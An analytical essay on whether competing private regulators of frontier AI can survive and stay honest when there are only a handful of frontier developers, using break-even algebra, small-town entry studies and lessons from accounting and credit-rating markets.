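# Can Private Regulators Compete When There Are Only a Few Frontier AI Developers?

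## The proposal for competing private regulators and the problem of too few clients

In a regulatory market, a government sets the outcomes an industry must achieve, licenses private organizations to oversee companies against those outcomes, and requires each company to buy oversight from one of them. The government keeps the political decision about how much risk or unfairness is acceptable. The licensed organizations, called private regulators here, develop the tests, monitoring and technical requirements for achieving the outcomes, and compete with one another for clients. Some recent US laws and bills include a related idea, in which a state licenses or designates an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess AI developers or their systems.

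*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a market of competing private regulators for artificial intelligence nearly three years before the release of ChatGPT. Jack Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, which would now be one of the regulated companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, had already sketched the general model in a book on law and the global economy. The journal version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), keeps the model almost unchanged and adds a worked example about the most advanced AI systems.

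Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a word like "fair" or "robust" into something an engineer can test, so most have left the detail to private standards bodies. The people on those bodies' committees mostly work for the companies that will adopt the standards, and nobody elected them to decide how a society should trade innovation against discrimination or accidents. The resulting standards also lack detail. The ISO standard that contains requirements for AI systems obliges a business to adopt objectives such as fairness but leaves it to work out what they mean. Hadfield and Clark think a market of competing private regulators would let governments set the goals again and still attract investors and engineers to building regulatory tools, as markets already do for AI.

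### How the market would work

The proposal involves companies that build or use AI, private regulators, and the governments that oversee both. A company signs a contract with a regulator. That contract, together with government authorization, gives the regulator the power to impose requirements and collect fines. The regulator could write rules and send inspectors, as a public agency does, but Hadfield and Clark hope for more inventive methods. A regulator of self-driving cars, for instance, might apply machine learning to a data feed from the vehicles to spot behavior that raises the risk of a crash.

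To get a license, a regulator has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes the government has set. An outcome can be a number, such as a ceiling on accident rates, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. The government keeps checking after it grants the license. For example, it might audit a random sample of transactions from all the banks under one regulator to estimate how much money laundering gets through. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the license of a regulator that falls short.

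Companies must choose a regulator, but they may choose which one, and they may switch. Hadfield and Clark say that companies will choose on cost and efficiency, and that regulators will not compete on how well they meet public goals. Licensing is supposed to hold every regulator to the same standard, so that the public is equally protected when a company moves to a cheaper one. The risk is regulator shopping, in which a company chooses, or threatens to choose, the regulator it expects to be most lenient. Licensing prevents this only if the government can tell when a regulator has fallen below the standard. Otherwise, the government can't distinguish a lenient regulator from an efficient one, and the lenient one is probably cheaper to run.

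The required outcome is much easier to observe in some of the proposal's examples than in others. Road accidents are frequent and easy to count. The worked example for advanced AI is red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and the public goal is to keep models from helping anyone make biological weapons. Governments would announce a date by which developers must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would then judge applicants against a general principle, roughly that their work justifies high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot get a model to help make such weapons. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means and revise the definition as they learned. That is a sensible way to begin, but this standard is much harder to measure than an accident rate.

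Hadfield and Clark say that competition among private regulators works only if a field has enough business to support several of them, clients can switch regulators fairly easily, and the government's threat to revoke a regulator's license is believable. Whether the threat is believable depends partly on the government's own technical skill and partly on the other two conditions. If only one regulator can test a certain kind of system, revoking its license would leave companies with nobody to hire, so the government will hesitate to do it, and everyone will know that.

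### The concession on scale

The authors concede that the proposal may fail because there are too few clients. If only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, they write, "it will be difficult to sustain a competitive market of regulators". Each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some of them, or it has little reason to keep investing in better methods. The passage is nearly identical in the preprint and the journal article. In 2020 a reader could take it as a caveat about a hypothetical part of AI, but it now applies to the part of the industry that worries legislators most.

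Economists would call a market with so few clients thin, meaning that a single client's choice can change prices or determine which regulators survive. Hadfield and Clark propose remedies for weak competition, including antitrust law, caps on each regulator's market share, and rules that make switching easier. These would help if a regulator became too dominant or clients felt stuck, but they would not add clients to the market. A cap can even backfire, since with four developers and a limit of one quarter of the market, no regulator could take on a second client.

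One argument for the proposal also weakens when there are few developers. Hadfield and Clark say a government would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But a government with only five developers to watch saves no effort by licensing five regulators and watching them instead. It might still gain expertise, but that is a different argument.

They look mainly to the worldwide market for extra scale. Regulators would get licenses from many countries, and each country would keep its own requirements. In their facial recognition example, seven regulators use three methods (checks on training data, statistical tests of the working system, and panels of human reviewers). Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a vendor picks a regulator licensed where it wants to sell. They argue that a bigger market supports more regulators and makes monopoly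 less likely.

This seems right for facial recognition, where a market that spans several countries can pool local vendors that no single country has in large numbers. But the leading AI developers already sell across much of the world, so a worldwide market would contain mostly the same companies, and a regulator that oversees OpenAI in thirty countries would still have only one client.

A regulator whose tests are accepted by thirty governments does have a better-funded client, and it can more easily justify a large fee. That helps it cover its fixed cost, which is what it must spend to operate at all, however many clients it has. But its client dependence, the share of its income it would lose if one client left, does not fall. If anything it rises, because the income from all thirty countries would leave together. The preprint's own example is a worldwide market with two clients. An imaginary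 Search Oversight Inc. regulates Google's search results in many of the countries where Google does business, and Microsoft's Bing may use the same regulator or another.

New clients would have to come from developers based elsewhere, above all in China. Hadfield and Clark point out that the United States and China need not agree on standards, because each can license only the regulators it trusts. But if the two license different regulators, the worldwide market splits in two. A lab might also hire two regulators to satisfy two sets of countries. That would add contracts, but the lab would lose the single, simple compliance process that made going global attractive.

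### Counting the clients

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Reasonable counts for late 2026 range from three to about a dozen, depending on the definition.

The number of frontier developers is smallest when judged by capability. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count "three, maybe three and a half" players: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Their essay argues against the view that AI tends toward monopoly, so they had no reason to undercount.

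Counting the biggest spenders on computing gives five frontier developers. Developers rarely publish this spending, so the research group Epoch AI estimates it from company disclosures, power capacity and press reports. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) at the top for 2025 and 2026. Its data do not yet include the leading Chinese labs, which it regards as frontier developers in principle, so five is the number of very big spenders but undercounts serious competitors.

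A revenue test gives a similar count. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year, according to Baker Botts's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025). When an earlier draft set the revenue line at $100 million, an explainer called *SB 53 FAQs* named only OpenAI and xAI as known to pass both tests. That list is now out of date, since Anthropic has described itself as a developer under the law, and Google and Meta far exceed either revenue line, so only the computing test is in doubt for them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks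 as US and European deadlines approached. It is fairly safe to infer that all five pass both tests, though companies also publish such frameworks for other reasons.

A threshold based on computing power alone can cover more developers if it is set low enough. In a list running to about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Twelve developers made them, including ByteDance, Huawei, Mistral, Nvidia and Saudi Aramco. Only two of the models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were estimated to exceed California's threshold, which is ten times higher, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Other models will have crossed that threshold since.

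*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, also lists twelve companies, all of which had published policies for handling severe risks from their models. Only six companies are on both this list and Epoch AI's. Naver, G42 and Magic had published policies but had no model on Epoch AI's list, while ByteDance and Huawei had models on that list but were not on METR's.

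Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Baker Botts took this to mean that the law would soon cover far more companies. It may, but the forecast is for models, and one company can make many. By a count of Epoch AI's list of 33 models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19. Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030 also has only about 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, and one company could easily make several of those. The conservative scenario has 3 such models and the aggressive one has 56.

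Still, a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. The 10^25 threshold was at the leading edge when GPT-4 appeared in 2023, and about two years later a dozen developers had crossed it. Goldstein and Salib expect this pattern to last, because a model that matches the best of six months ago costs a fraction as much to train. A legislature could therefore get more clients for private regulators by leaving its threshold alone. The extra clients would be companies whose models were no longer the most dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation objects to covering such companies in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), because a threshold that is too broad burdens relatively harmless models. California reviews its definitions every year, and if the threshold moves with the frontier, private regulators will have few clients by design.

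*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's scheme, in which developers who accept certification by a licensed private body gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball counts the small number of frontier developers as an advantage, since keeping track of them would not require a large new bureaucracy. But his safeguard against lax regulators depends on regulators having several clients. When the government revokes a regulator's license, all of its clients lose protection, so a careful company has reason to avoid a regulator that also serves a careless one. If five developers are spread over four regulators, three of those regulators have one client each, so a careless developer there would not drive any careful ones away. Ball also expects some regulators to specialize in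 open models or in startups selling AI agents, which points toward a different and much larger client base, the deployers that use AI in their own products or decisions.

### Three claims inside one objection

"Too few clients" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may count against another.

One claim is that there are too few clients to cover the fixed costs of several regulators. This is the easiest claim to answer, at least in theory, because frontier developers are rich, testing their models costs little compared with training them, and a government could subsidize a regulator whose fees fell short.

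Another problem is that the clients are too powerful for regulators to discipline. In a market with one buyer (a monopsony) or a few (an oligopsony), buyers can press sellers on price and terms, which here include how closely the regulator examines the developer. High fees ease the solvency problem but make this one worse, because the more a regulator earns from a developer, the more it stands to lose by failing that developer's model.

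The remaining claim is that there are too few cases to tell a good regulator from a bad one. Suppose, for illustration, that each client has a 1 percent chance of a serious incident each year under a good regulator and a 2 percent chance under a bad one. If each regulator has two clients for five years, the chance that neither regulator sees a serious incident is about 74 percent (0.99^10 × 0.98^10), and in that case the government learns almost nothing about which is better. With 200 clients each, the government would expect around 10 incidents under the good regulator and 20 under the bad one, a gap that auditors would usually notice. Having rich clients and honest regulators would not solve this problem, because it comes from the small number of cases.

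Hadfield and Clark have a partial answer to this problem. A government can test a regulator's procedures without waiting for disasters by attacking them itself and seeing what gets through, as they suggest for drones. For frontier models, officials or people they hire would try to break systems that a private regulator had passed. Such tests could supply the missing cases, but they would require much of the technical skill that governments were said to lack when private regulators were proposed. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit people with that skill.

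## Economic theory: how many regulators a few clients can support

The claim that a few clients can't cover the costs of several regulators can be expressed in simple algebra. Suppose N frontier developers ("labs") must each hire a private regulator and pay it a yearly fee p. Serving one lab costs the regulator v, mostly in staff time and computing. Each regulator also has a fixed cost F for secure offices, a core research team and a license. If m regulators share the labs equally, each serves N/m labs and earns a profit of (N/m)(p − v) − F. A regulator that loses money eventually closes, so the number of regulators can be at most N(p − v)/F, rounded down.

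### The break-even condition at work

The following figures are invented, and real costs would change the answers but not the formula. Suppose six labs each pay a fee of $10 million, each lab costs $4 million to serve, and each regulator has a fixed cost of $15 million. The labs together provide a margin of $36 million, which covers the fixed costs of two regulators but not three. If the fixed cost is $30 million, the margin covers only one. If the fixed cost stays at $15 million but the fee rises to $30 million, the formula gives ten.

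The formula gives ten regulators for six labs because it lets regulators share a lab. If each lab hires just one regulator, as in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, at most six regulators can operate, with one lab each. Each would earn $26 million against $15 million of fixed cost, and would close if its only client left. The regulators would face the risk of losing clients, as Hadfield and Clark wanted, but none would have several clients.

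The number of regulators depends on the total margin, N(p − v), not on the number of clients alone. A thousand small companies that each leave a regulator $30,000 after costs provide $30 million, enough for two regulators. Six labs paying $30 million each provide $156 million after costs. A few clients can therefore support several regulators if fees are high and the law makes labs buy. Without a mandate, a lab would drop the service once the fee exceeded what it thought the service was worth. Under a mandate, competition between regulators and the labs' bargaining power limit fees instead.

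The formal model of regulatory markets in *Both eyes open* (2023) does not fix the number of regulators, which depends on how many the policy attracts, either new ones founded by former AI company staff or existing institutions that divide up the market. Some of them may not last because they must break even, and price competition makes this more likely.

In the first example, two regulators each charge a $10 million fee. They undercut each other to win clients until the fee falls to $8 million. Each then earns $12 million from its three labs after the cost of serving them, which doesn't cover its $15 million fixed cost, so one of them leaves. The survivor has all six labs, can raise the fee back to $10 million, and makes a $21 million profit each year. That profit might attract a new regulator, but it would expect the fee to fall again once it entered, so it may well stay out.

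With six labs, the lowest fee that keeps m regulators open is v + mF/N, which here is $4 million plus $2.5 million per regulator.

| Regulators | Lowest fee per lab | Total bill for six labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.5 million | $39 million |
| 2 | $9 million | $54 million |
| 3 | $11.5 million | $69 million |
| 6 | $19 million | $114 million |

In the extreme case, two identical regulators undercut each other until their fees fall to the $4 million serving cost, which leaves neither with anything to cover its fixed cost. Anyone who foresaw this would not open a second regulator. Price competition in real markets is rarely that harsh, but it seems to push in the same direction. The economist George Symeonidis found that tougher price competition made UK manufacturing industries more concentrated. A government could keep two regulators in business by forbidding fees below $9 million, but it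 would then lose much of the competition on cost that Hadfield and Clark were counting on.

### Evidence from small towns

Nobody can yet observe how far a second regulator would push down the fee. The classic evidence on small markets in general comes from Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*. They rarely had data on prices or costs, so they relied on the number of sellers in each town.

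Suppose a town needs 1,000 people to keep one dentist in business. If a second dentist didn't affect prices, a town of 2,000 could support two. If two dentists appear only in towns of at least 3,500, each must earn less per resident served when there is a rival. Ellison's MIT lecture slides, *Entry*, give the simplest version as (S_N/N) × π_N = F, where S_N is the smallest town that supports N sellers, π_N is profit per resident served with N sellers, and F is each seller's fixed cost. This is the regulators' break-even condition with residents in place of labs.

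Bresnahan and Reiss studied 202 isolated towns, typically county seats in the western United States, each at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people. They counted doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers from telephone books and trade listings, then visited some of the towns to check. A town needed about 500 people to support one druggist or tire dealer, 700 to 900 to support one doctor or dentist, and at least twice as many to support one plumber as to support one doctor.

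The second seller made the largest difference. In one version of the estimates, the number of people needed per doctor rose by a factor of 1.98 with the second doctor, by 1.10 with the third, and not at all with the fourth. If it takes 900 people to support one doctor, it takes about 3,500 to support two, 5,900 to support three and 7,800 to support four. Tire dealers followed a similar pattern (1.85, 1.28 and 1.04), while a second plumber changed almost nothing. Ellison reads the results as showing that profit per customer falls by 40 to 50 percent when the second firm enters, in every trade except plumbing, and has stopped falling by the fourth.

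Bresnahan and Reiss checked this against prices by telephoning tire dealers in 1990. Prices were similar in towns with one or two dealers, and lower in towns with three to five, where they also differed little. Towns with five dealers had prices about 8 percent lower than towns with one. Prices in the San Francisco Bay Area were roughly another 20 percent lower, so the effect of competition in the small towns had leveled off well before prices reached big-city levels.

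This suggests that three or four regulators might provide most of the competition that any small number can, but supporting that many would take a lot of clients. If a second regulator halved the margin on each lab from $6 million to $3 million, two regulators would need ten labs to break even, whereas one regulator needs only three, so a market with six labs would end up with one regulator.

I would not lean hard on the exact ratios, and a town doctor differs from an AI regulator in obvious ways.

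A doctor has hundreds of patients, so losing one does not threaten the practice. Ellison adds that many of these towns were shrinking, and a firm that has already paid to set up may stay in a town it would no longer choose to enter. The result also varies by trade. *Entry in Monopoly Markets* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1990), an earlier study of car dealers, found that a second dealer did not reduce margins by much. Car dealers were an exception in the 1991 study too, because the fourth dealer needed far more customers than the pattern in other trades would predict. Sellers compete hardest when customers can easily substitute one for another, and the fourth dealer was typically the town's second General Motors dealer, and so the first to sell the same make as a rival.

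Extra sellers can also be wasteful. Ellison summarizes a study by Berry and Waldfogel of 135 US radio markets, in which 2,509 stations operated where about 649 would have been best for stations and advertisers combined. Most new stations took listeners from existing ones, and each had its own fixed costs. The calculation doesn't count what listeners gained from variety. By the same logic, a second regulator that repeats the first one's tests adds $15 million to the labs' bill and is worth having only if competition leads to better or more honest testing.

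### When regulators compete by spending

The analysis so far has taken the fixed cost as given, but in many industries firms choose it. The economist John Sutton built a theory of market structure on that choice and tested it on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Some spending, such as advertising or research, makes every unit a firm sells more attractive, so it is worth more to firms that sell more. When a market grows, firms therefore spend more, their rivals have to match them, and the extra revenue goes into higher fixed costs instead of supporting new firms.

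This changes the most hopeful of the invented examples, with the $30 million fee. If one regulator spends $50 million a year on better testing and labs prefer it, the others must match that spending or lose their clients. The $156 million margin then supports three regulators, or two if each spends $75 million. Higher fees may therefore lead to better-equipped regulators but not many more of them.

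*Auditor Size and Audit Quality Revisited* (Sirois, Marmousez and Simunic, 2016) applies the theory to accounting, where Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the Big Four) audit most large companies. In the paper's model, audit firms first pay a basic cost to enter the market. They then choose how much to invest in "audit technology", which includes training, software and brand. Finally, they compete for clients, who pick the firm with the best ratio of technology to hourly price. Once the market passes a certain size, each firm gains by investing more than the minimum, and further market growth mostly raises investment.

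The number of firms that survive depends on how steeply the cost of better technology rises, measured by a parameter γ. In Sutton's standard version of the model, technology of level δ costs (a/γ)(δ^γ − 1), where a is a constant, and the number of firms N in a very large market solves N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2. If γ is 4.5, exactly four firms survive, whether clients spend $10 billion or $100 billion. If γ is 2, so that costs rise more slowly, only two survive.

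There is some evidence for this. Sirois and colleagues cite a study by Penno and Walther which found that US audit markets were more concentrated than those for legal services or advertising, and most concentrated in the largest cities. They also mention Deloitte's plan to spend $300 million on a training center in Texas. Symeonidis found that larger markets had lower concentration in ordinary UK industries, but that this did not hold where advertising or research spending was high. Sirois and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that each of the Big Four dominates its own segment and hardly competes with the others. In that case their spending would not need to escalate.

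Smaller audit firms survive because some clients can't afford the Big Four or don't value what they add. Frontier AI has few such clients, since every lab is large and rich and has unusually complex systems to test. Smaller firms also do not easily move up to larger clients. In an older study, *Competition and choice in the UK audit market*, the consultancy Oxera concluded that mid-tier firms were unlikely to start auditing Britain's largest listed companies because they faced high entry costs, a long wait to recover them and clients' bias toward bigger names. Oxera also warned that losing one of the Big Four would force officials to make exceptions to auditor independence rules. Its *Four ever Competition remedies in the audit market* (2018) described a market structure largely unchanged since 2002.

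The theory does not guarantee that the spending improves safety. Sirois and colleagues assume that the people who choose the auditor want a thorough audit, and note that the result fails if those people have other interests. In the model, investment in reputation or cheaper procedures produces the same concentration. A lab might reward a regulator for approvals that don't delay a product launch, and regulators would then compete to build the fastest process.

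### Hiring several specialists

One reply is that a lab could hire several regulators, such as one for biological weapons, another for cyberattacks and another for deceptive behavior. Six labs would then generate far more than six contracts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect a similar arrangement, in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit and subcontracts to specialists with skills it lacks.

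Labs already buy outside testing in this way. OpenAI arranged separate assessments of GPT-5 for long-running autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrow. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.

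But the break-even condition applies to each specialty separately, and each specialty still has only six clients. Suppose the market in the first example splits into four equal specialties, with a fee of $2.5 million and a serving cost of $1 million per client, and a fixed cost of $3.75 million per regulator. Each specialty supports two regulators, just as the undivided market did, so eight regulators share 24 contracts and each still has one rival. Fixed costs probably won't divide so neatly, because every specialist needs its own managers, secure computing and license. If each one's fixed cost is $6 million, each specialty supports only one regulator, and four monopolies hold the 24 contracts. As with the car dealers, a biology tester puts little competitive pressure on a hacking tester. Neighboring specialists might compete more, since Apollo Research and Transluce both study deception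 and could probably take over some of each other's work.

Specialization can make a regulator less dependent on each client. A sole specialist with six equal clients gets a sixth of its income from each, while a generalist with three gets a third. Even a sixth is more than the 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees that is the usual benchmark for a worrying share in accounting. To stay under 15 percent, one regulator needs at least seven equal clients, and two regulators need fourteen between them. Brundage and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest either a higher limit for frontier AI or using auditors who also serve other AI companies.

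The reply works better if specialists sell to the regulators instead of to the labs. A general regulator that buys its biology testing doesn't need its own biology team, so its fixed cost (F) falls and its cost per client (v) rises. If F drops from $15 million to $9 million while v rises from $4 million to $5 million, six labs can support three general regulators instead of two. But all three might depend on the same biology specialist. If its tests were poor, every lab's oversight would share the flaw, and a government would find it very hard to shut that specialist down.

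### Covering losses with outside money

The other reply is that regulators don't have to break even every year. At a fee of $8 million, each of the two regulators in the example loses $3 million a year, so $15 million in capital would cover one regulator's losses for five years.

Investors would do this only if they expected profits later, which could come from growth in the number of labs. With eight labs instead of six, both regulators would cover their costs at the $8 million fee, so an investor who expected two more labs could sensibly wait. If no new labs appear, the investor's best hope is that its regulator outlasts the other and then raises the fee, which would end the competition that the money was supposed to preserve. Capital can also speed up the spending race that Sutton described, because a well-funded regulator can raise the standard its rivals have to match.

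Independence rules limit who may invest. Oxera's *Ownership rules of audit firms*, another older study, reported that all EU member states required qualified auditors to hold a majority of the votes in an audit firm, and some required 75 percent or more. Oxera thought looser rules could attract investment and new firms, though they might reduce independence. The case for a similar rule would be stronger for AI regulators, since many investors who could put tens of millions into one probably already have money in a lab.

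Donors don't need a return, and in the example $6 million a year from them would keep both regulators open at the $8 million fee for as long as the donations lasted. The money would also have to cover legal risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less capital than AI developers and might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits.

They also want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to pay for research that makes deep audits feasible and affordable. Shared methods and tools would lower every regulator's fixed cost. A cut from $15 million to $12 million would let both regulators break even at the $8 million fee, with no further grants. But if regulators compete by outspending each other, they may spend the savings on that competition, and the market could still end up with one regulator.

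## Economic theory: what a powerful client can do to its regulator

A private regulator that covers its costs may still depend too heavily on its clients to fail one of their models. The textbook example of a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, is a town where one mine employs everybody. Miners who can't move away accept a lower wage than they would get if several mines were hiring. The owner also hires fewer of them, because hiring one more means raising the wage for all the others.

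Frontier labs, as the few buyers of oversight, would have similar power. But if the law makes every lab hire a regulator, a lab can't hold the price down by buying less, so its power comes from being able to switch regulators. A lab that switches loses perhaps a few months explaining its systems to new people. The regulator it leaves still has to pay for secure offices and for staff who know that lab's models, and it may wait years for another client of the same size.

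### Pressure on price and pressure on findings

A lab can use this power to get a lower fee or more favorable findings. A government could limit pressure on fees, which is easy to see, by setting a minimum. Pressure on findings is harder to detect. The regulator might shorten a test, agree to leave a risky feature out of scope, describe a critical flaw as moderate, or finish its report a week after the launch.

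Labs probably care more about findings than about fees. Suppose a lab has $20 billion in yearly revenue and a new model brings in a tenth of it. A one-week delay would cost about $38 million, nearly four times the $10 million yearly fee in the earlier example. Such a lab might pay above the going rate for a regulator that never delays anything. A minimum fee could add to the problem, because regulators that can't compete on price will look for other ways to compete, including leniency.

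### When the regulator has the power

The regulator has more power than the labs if the government instead licenses only one regulator and requires every lab to hire it. A lab that can't go elsewhere will pay up to the value of staying in the market. The regulator can raise its fee, work slowly, or demand tests that add little safety. Governments usually regulate such monopolies, as they do water companies, by capping prices, setting deadlines and hearing appeals. Doing this here would require much of the expertise that the private regulator was supposed to supply.

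The one advantage of having a single regulator is that no lab can punish it by leaving. But the regulator has little reason to try hard, since it keeps the same clients whether its tests are good or bad. The labs still have some power, because they control access to their models, can lobby the government that issued the license, and can offer the regulator's best staff much higher salaries.

### When honesty pays

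A small model shows how the number of clients affects a regulator's honesty. Suppose a regulator has k clients that pay equal fees, and one of them has a model that ought to fail. If the regulator reports the problem, that client leaves with probability q, so the regulator expects to lose q clients' worth of income. If it stays quiet, the government catches it with probability d and then revokes its license with probability r, which costs it all k clients. Its expected loss from laxity is d × r × k. Honesty pays when

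d × r ≥ q/k.

The table assumes a 50 percent chance that a client leaves after an adverse finding (q = 0.5). The last column also assumes that the government catches half of all laxity (d = 0.5).

| Equal clients (k) | Required d × r | Required chance of revocation if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 33% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 2% |

A regulator with 50 clients will stay strict even if the government is not very vigilant. If a regulator has only one client, the government must revoke its license every time it catches the regulator being lax, and even that is not enough if the government catches less than half of the laxity.

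The model leaves out conscience. Many people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities took the job because they worry about the danger, and they may report a flaw even if doing so hurts their employer. But their managers also have to keep the company in business, and the condition describes the pressure this puts on them.

The size of the fee doesn't appear in the condition because doubling every client's fee doubles both what the regulator can lose by being honest and what it can lose by getting caught. High fees do harm when they come from one client. If a client provides a share s of the regulator's income, the condition becomes d × r ≥ q × s, so a regulator with six clients, one of which provides half its income, is as exposed to that client as a regulator with two equal clients is to each of them.

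A lab can also reward leniency directly, for example with a consulting contract. If the reward is worth half a client's fees, a regulator with two clients needs d × r of at least 0.5 instead of 0.25. *Both eyes open* similarly warns that the prize for being first to market could be so large that a company's rewards would outweigh anything the government offers.

Hadfield and Clark count on easy switching to keep regulators competing, but it also raises q. For a regulator with three clients, raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the required d × r from 0.07 to 0.17. A government could reduce this effect by letting labs switch at any time except after an adverse finding, or by passing the finding to the next regulator.

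### Why governments hesitate to close a regulator

With six labs, having fewer regulators makes the condition easier to meet but makes revocation harder to carry out. If two regulators have three clients each and d is 0.5, the government must be willing to revoke a license a third of the time, and doing so would leave the other regulator with a monopoly. With six regulators, revocation would be easy, but each regulator would have only one client, so the government would have to be certain to revoke.

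Accounting provides the best-known case of a government holding back. In June 2002, a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five giant accounting firms, of destroying documents related to the energy company Enron. Its corporate clients left and around 28,000 people lost their jobs, The Spokesman-Review reported three years later. By then, prosecutors were building a case against KPMG, one of the four remaining firms.

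KPMG sold tax shelters that produced at least $11 billion in phony losses and, according to court papers, cost the United States at least $2.5 billion in evaded taxes. The ABA Journal's *Posturing Shown in KPMG Notes* reports that a KPMG lawyer told the Justice Department an indictment would start a "death spiral" that would disrupt the national economy. In August 2005, the department charged the firm with conspiracy without seeking an indictment and agreed to defer prosecution until the end of 2006.

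KPMG still faced substantial penalties. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) lists $456 million in fines, restitution and penalties, the closure of two parts of the firm's tax practice, and three years under an outside monitor. Prosecutors also indicted nine individuals. In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales* (2005), Gonzales explained the deferral by saying that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. He did not mention how few accounting firms remained. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale's *Deferred Prosecution Agreements* calls the prospect of only three major firms "undoubtedly" a prime rationale for the deferral. This is plausible, but it is an outside interpretation.

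KPMG's misconduct was in tax advice, which limits the comparison. Nicolaisen (2005), the SEC's chief accountant, noted in *Statement of Donald Nicolaisen, SEC Chief Accountant, Regarding KPMG LLP Agreement* that the violations did not arise under securities law. The PCAOB, which inspects auditors, said in *Board Issues Statement Regarding Oversight of KPMG* that it still had confidence in KPMG's audits. Officials were therefore weighing a punishment that might have destroyed the firm, as it had destroyed Andersen, rather than excusing bad audits. A government that wanted to close a lax AI regulator would face the same decision.

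The number of large US audit firms fell from eight in the 1980s to four. The US Government Accountability Office's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) reports that 82 percent of the large companies it surveyed saw their choice of auditor as limited to three firms or fewer. Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future* quotes a GAO warning about firms "believing they are 'too few to fail'" and the resulting moral hazard, in which a firm takes more risks because it expects the government to protect it.

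A low chance of revocation is less of a problem in accounting than it would be in frontier AI. Each of the Big Four had more than 1,000 public company clients in 2006. With 1,000 equal clients and q at 0.5, the required d × r is 0.0005, so a very small threat is enough. Audit clients vary widely in size, and the largest surely matter more than this calculation assumes. Private regulators of frontier AI would be protected from closure as the accountants are, but they would have far fewer clients.

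Fines could partly replace revocation. If the government takes a fraction f of a lax regulator's future income whenever it catches one, honesty pays when d × f ≥ q/k. With two clients and d at 0.5, the fine has to take half of the regulator's expected future income. KPMG could pay $456 million and stay in business. A regulator with two or three clients would probably go bankrupt, and the government would lose a regulator it can't spare. The government could instead punish the people responsible and spare the firm. GAO reported such a proposal for accounting, along with the objection that it might weaken a firm's incentive to do good work.

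### Whether reputation can replace the threat

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and since the 1970s the borrowers have paid them. The agencies have long argued that they would never inflate a rating, because their business depends on investors' trust. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines this argument in a formal model.

*Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of the theory, describes investors who don't know whether a rating agency always tells the truth or would lie for money. As the agency's record improves, investors trust it more, and it can charge more for a high rating. Because a project with a low rating doesn't go ahead and brings in no fee, a dishonest agency weighs today's fee for a high rating against the trust it would lose if the project later failed.

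Mathis and colleagues found that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products are its main business, the agency is lax at least some of the time, and once its reputation is good enough, it exploits that reputation by inflating every rating. As support, they show that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA, the top rating, rose over the eight years before they wrote. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence, since other things in the mortgage market changed too.

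A private regulator that earned all its income from frontier labs would resemble a credit rating agency that rates only complex financial products. It would have less to lose from a scandal than a regulator that also oversaw thousands of hospitals and banks. If a lab pays the same fee whether its model passes or fails, the regulator gains nothing this year by passing it, though it may still worry about losing next year's contract.

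Jeon and Lovo describe other conditions for reputation to work, and private regulators might fail to meet several of them. A new agency that has to win trust within a few years or go out of business can't credibly promise to be truthful, and a start-up regulator funded by investors is in that position.

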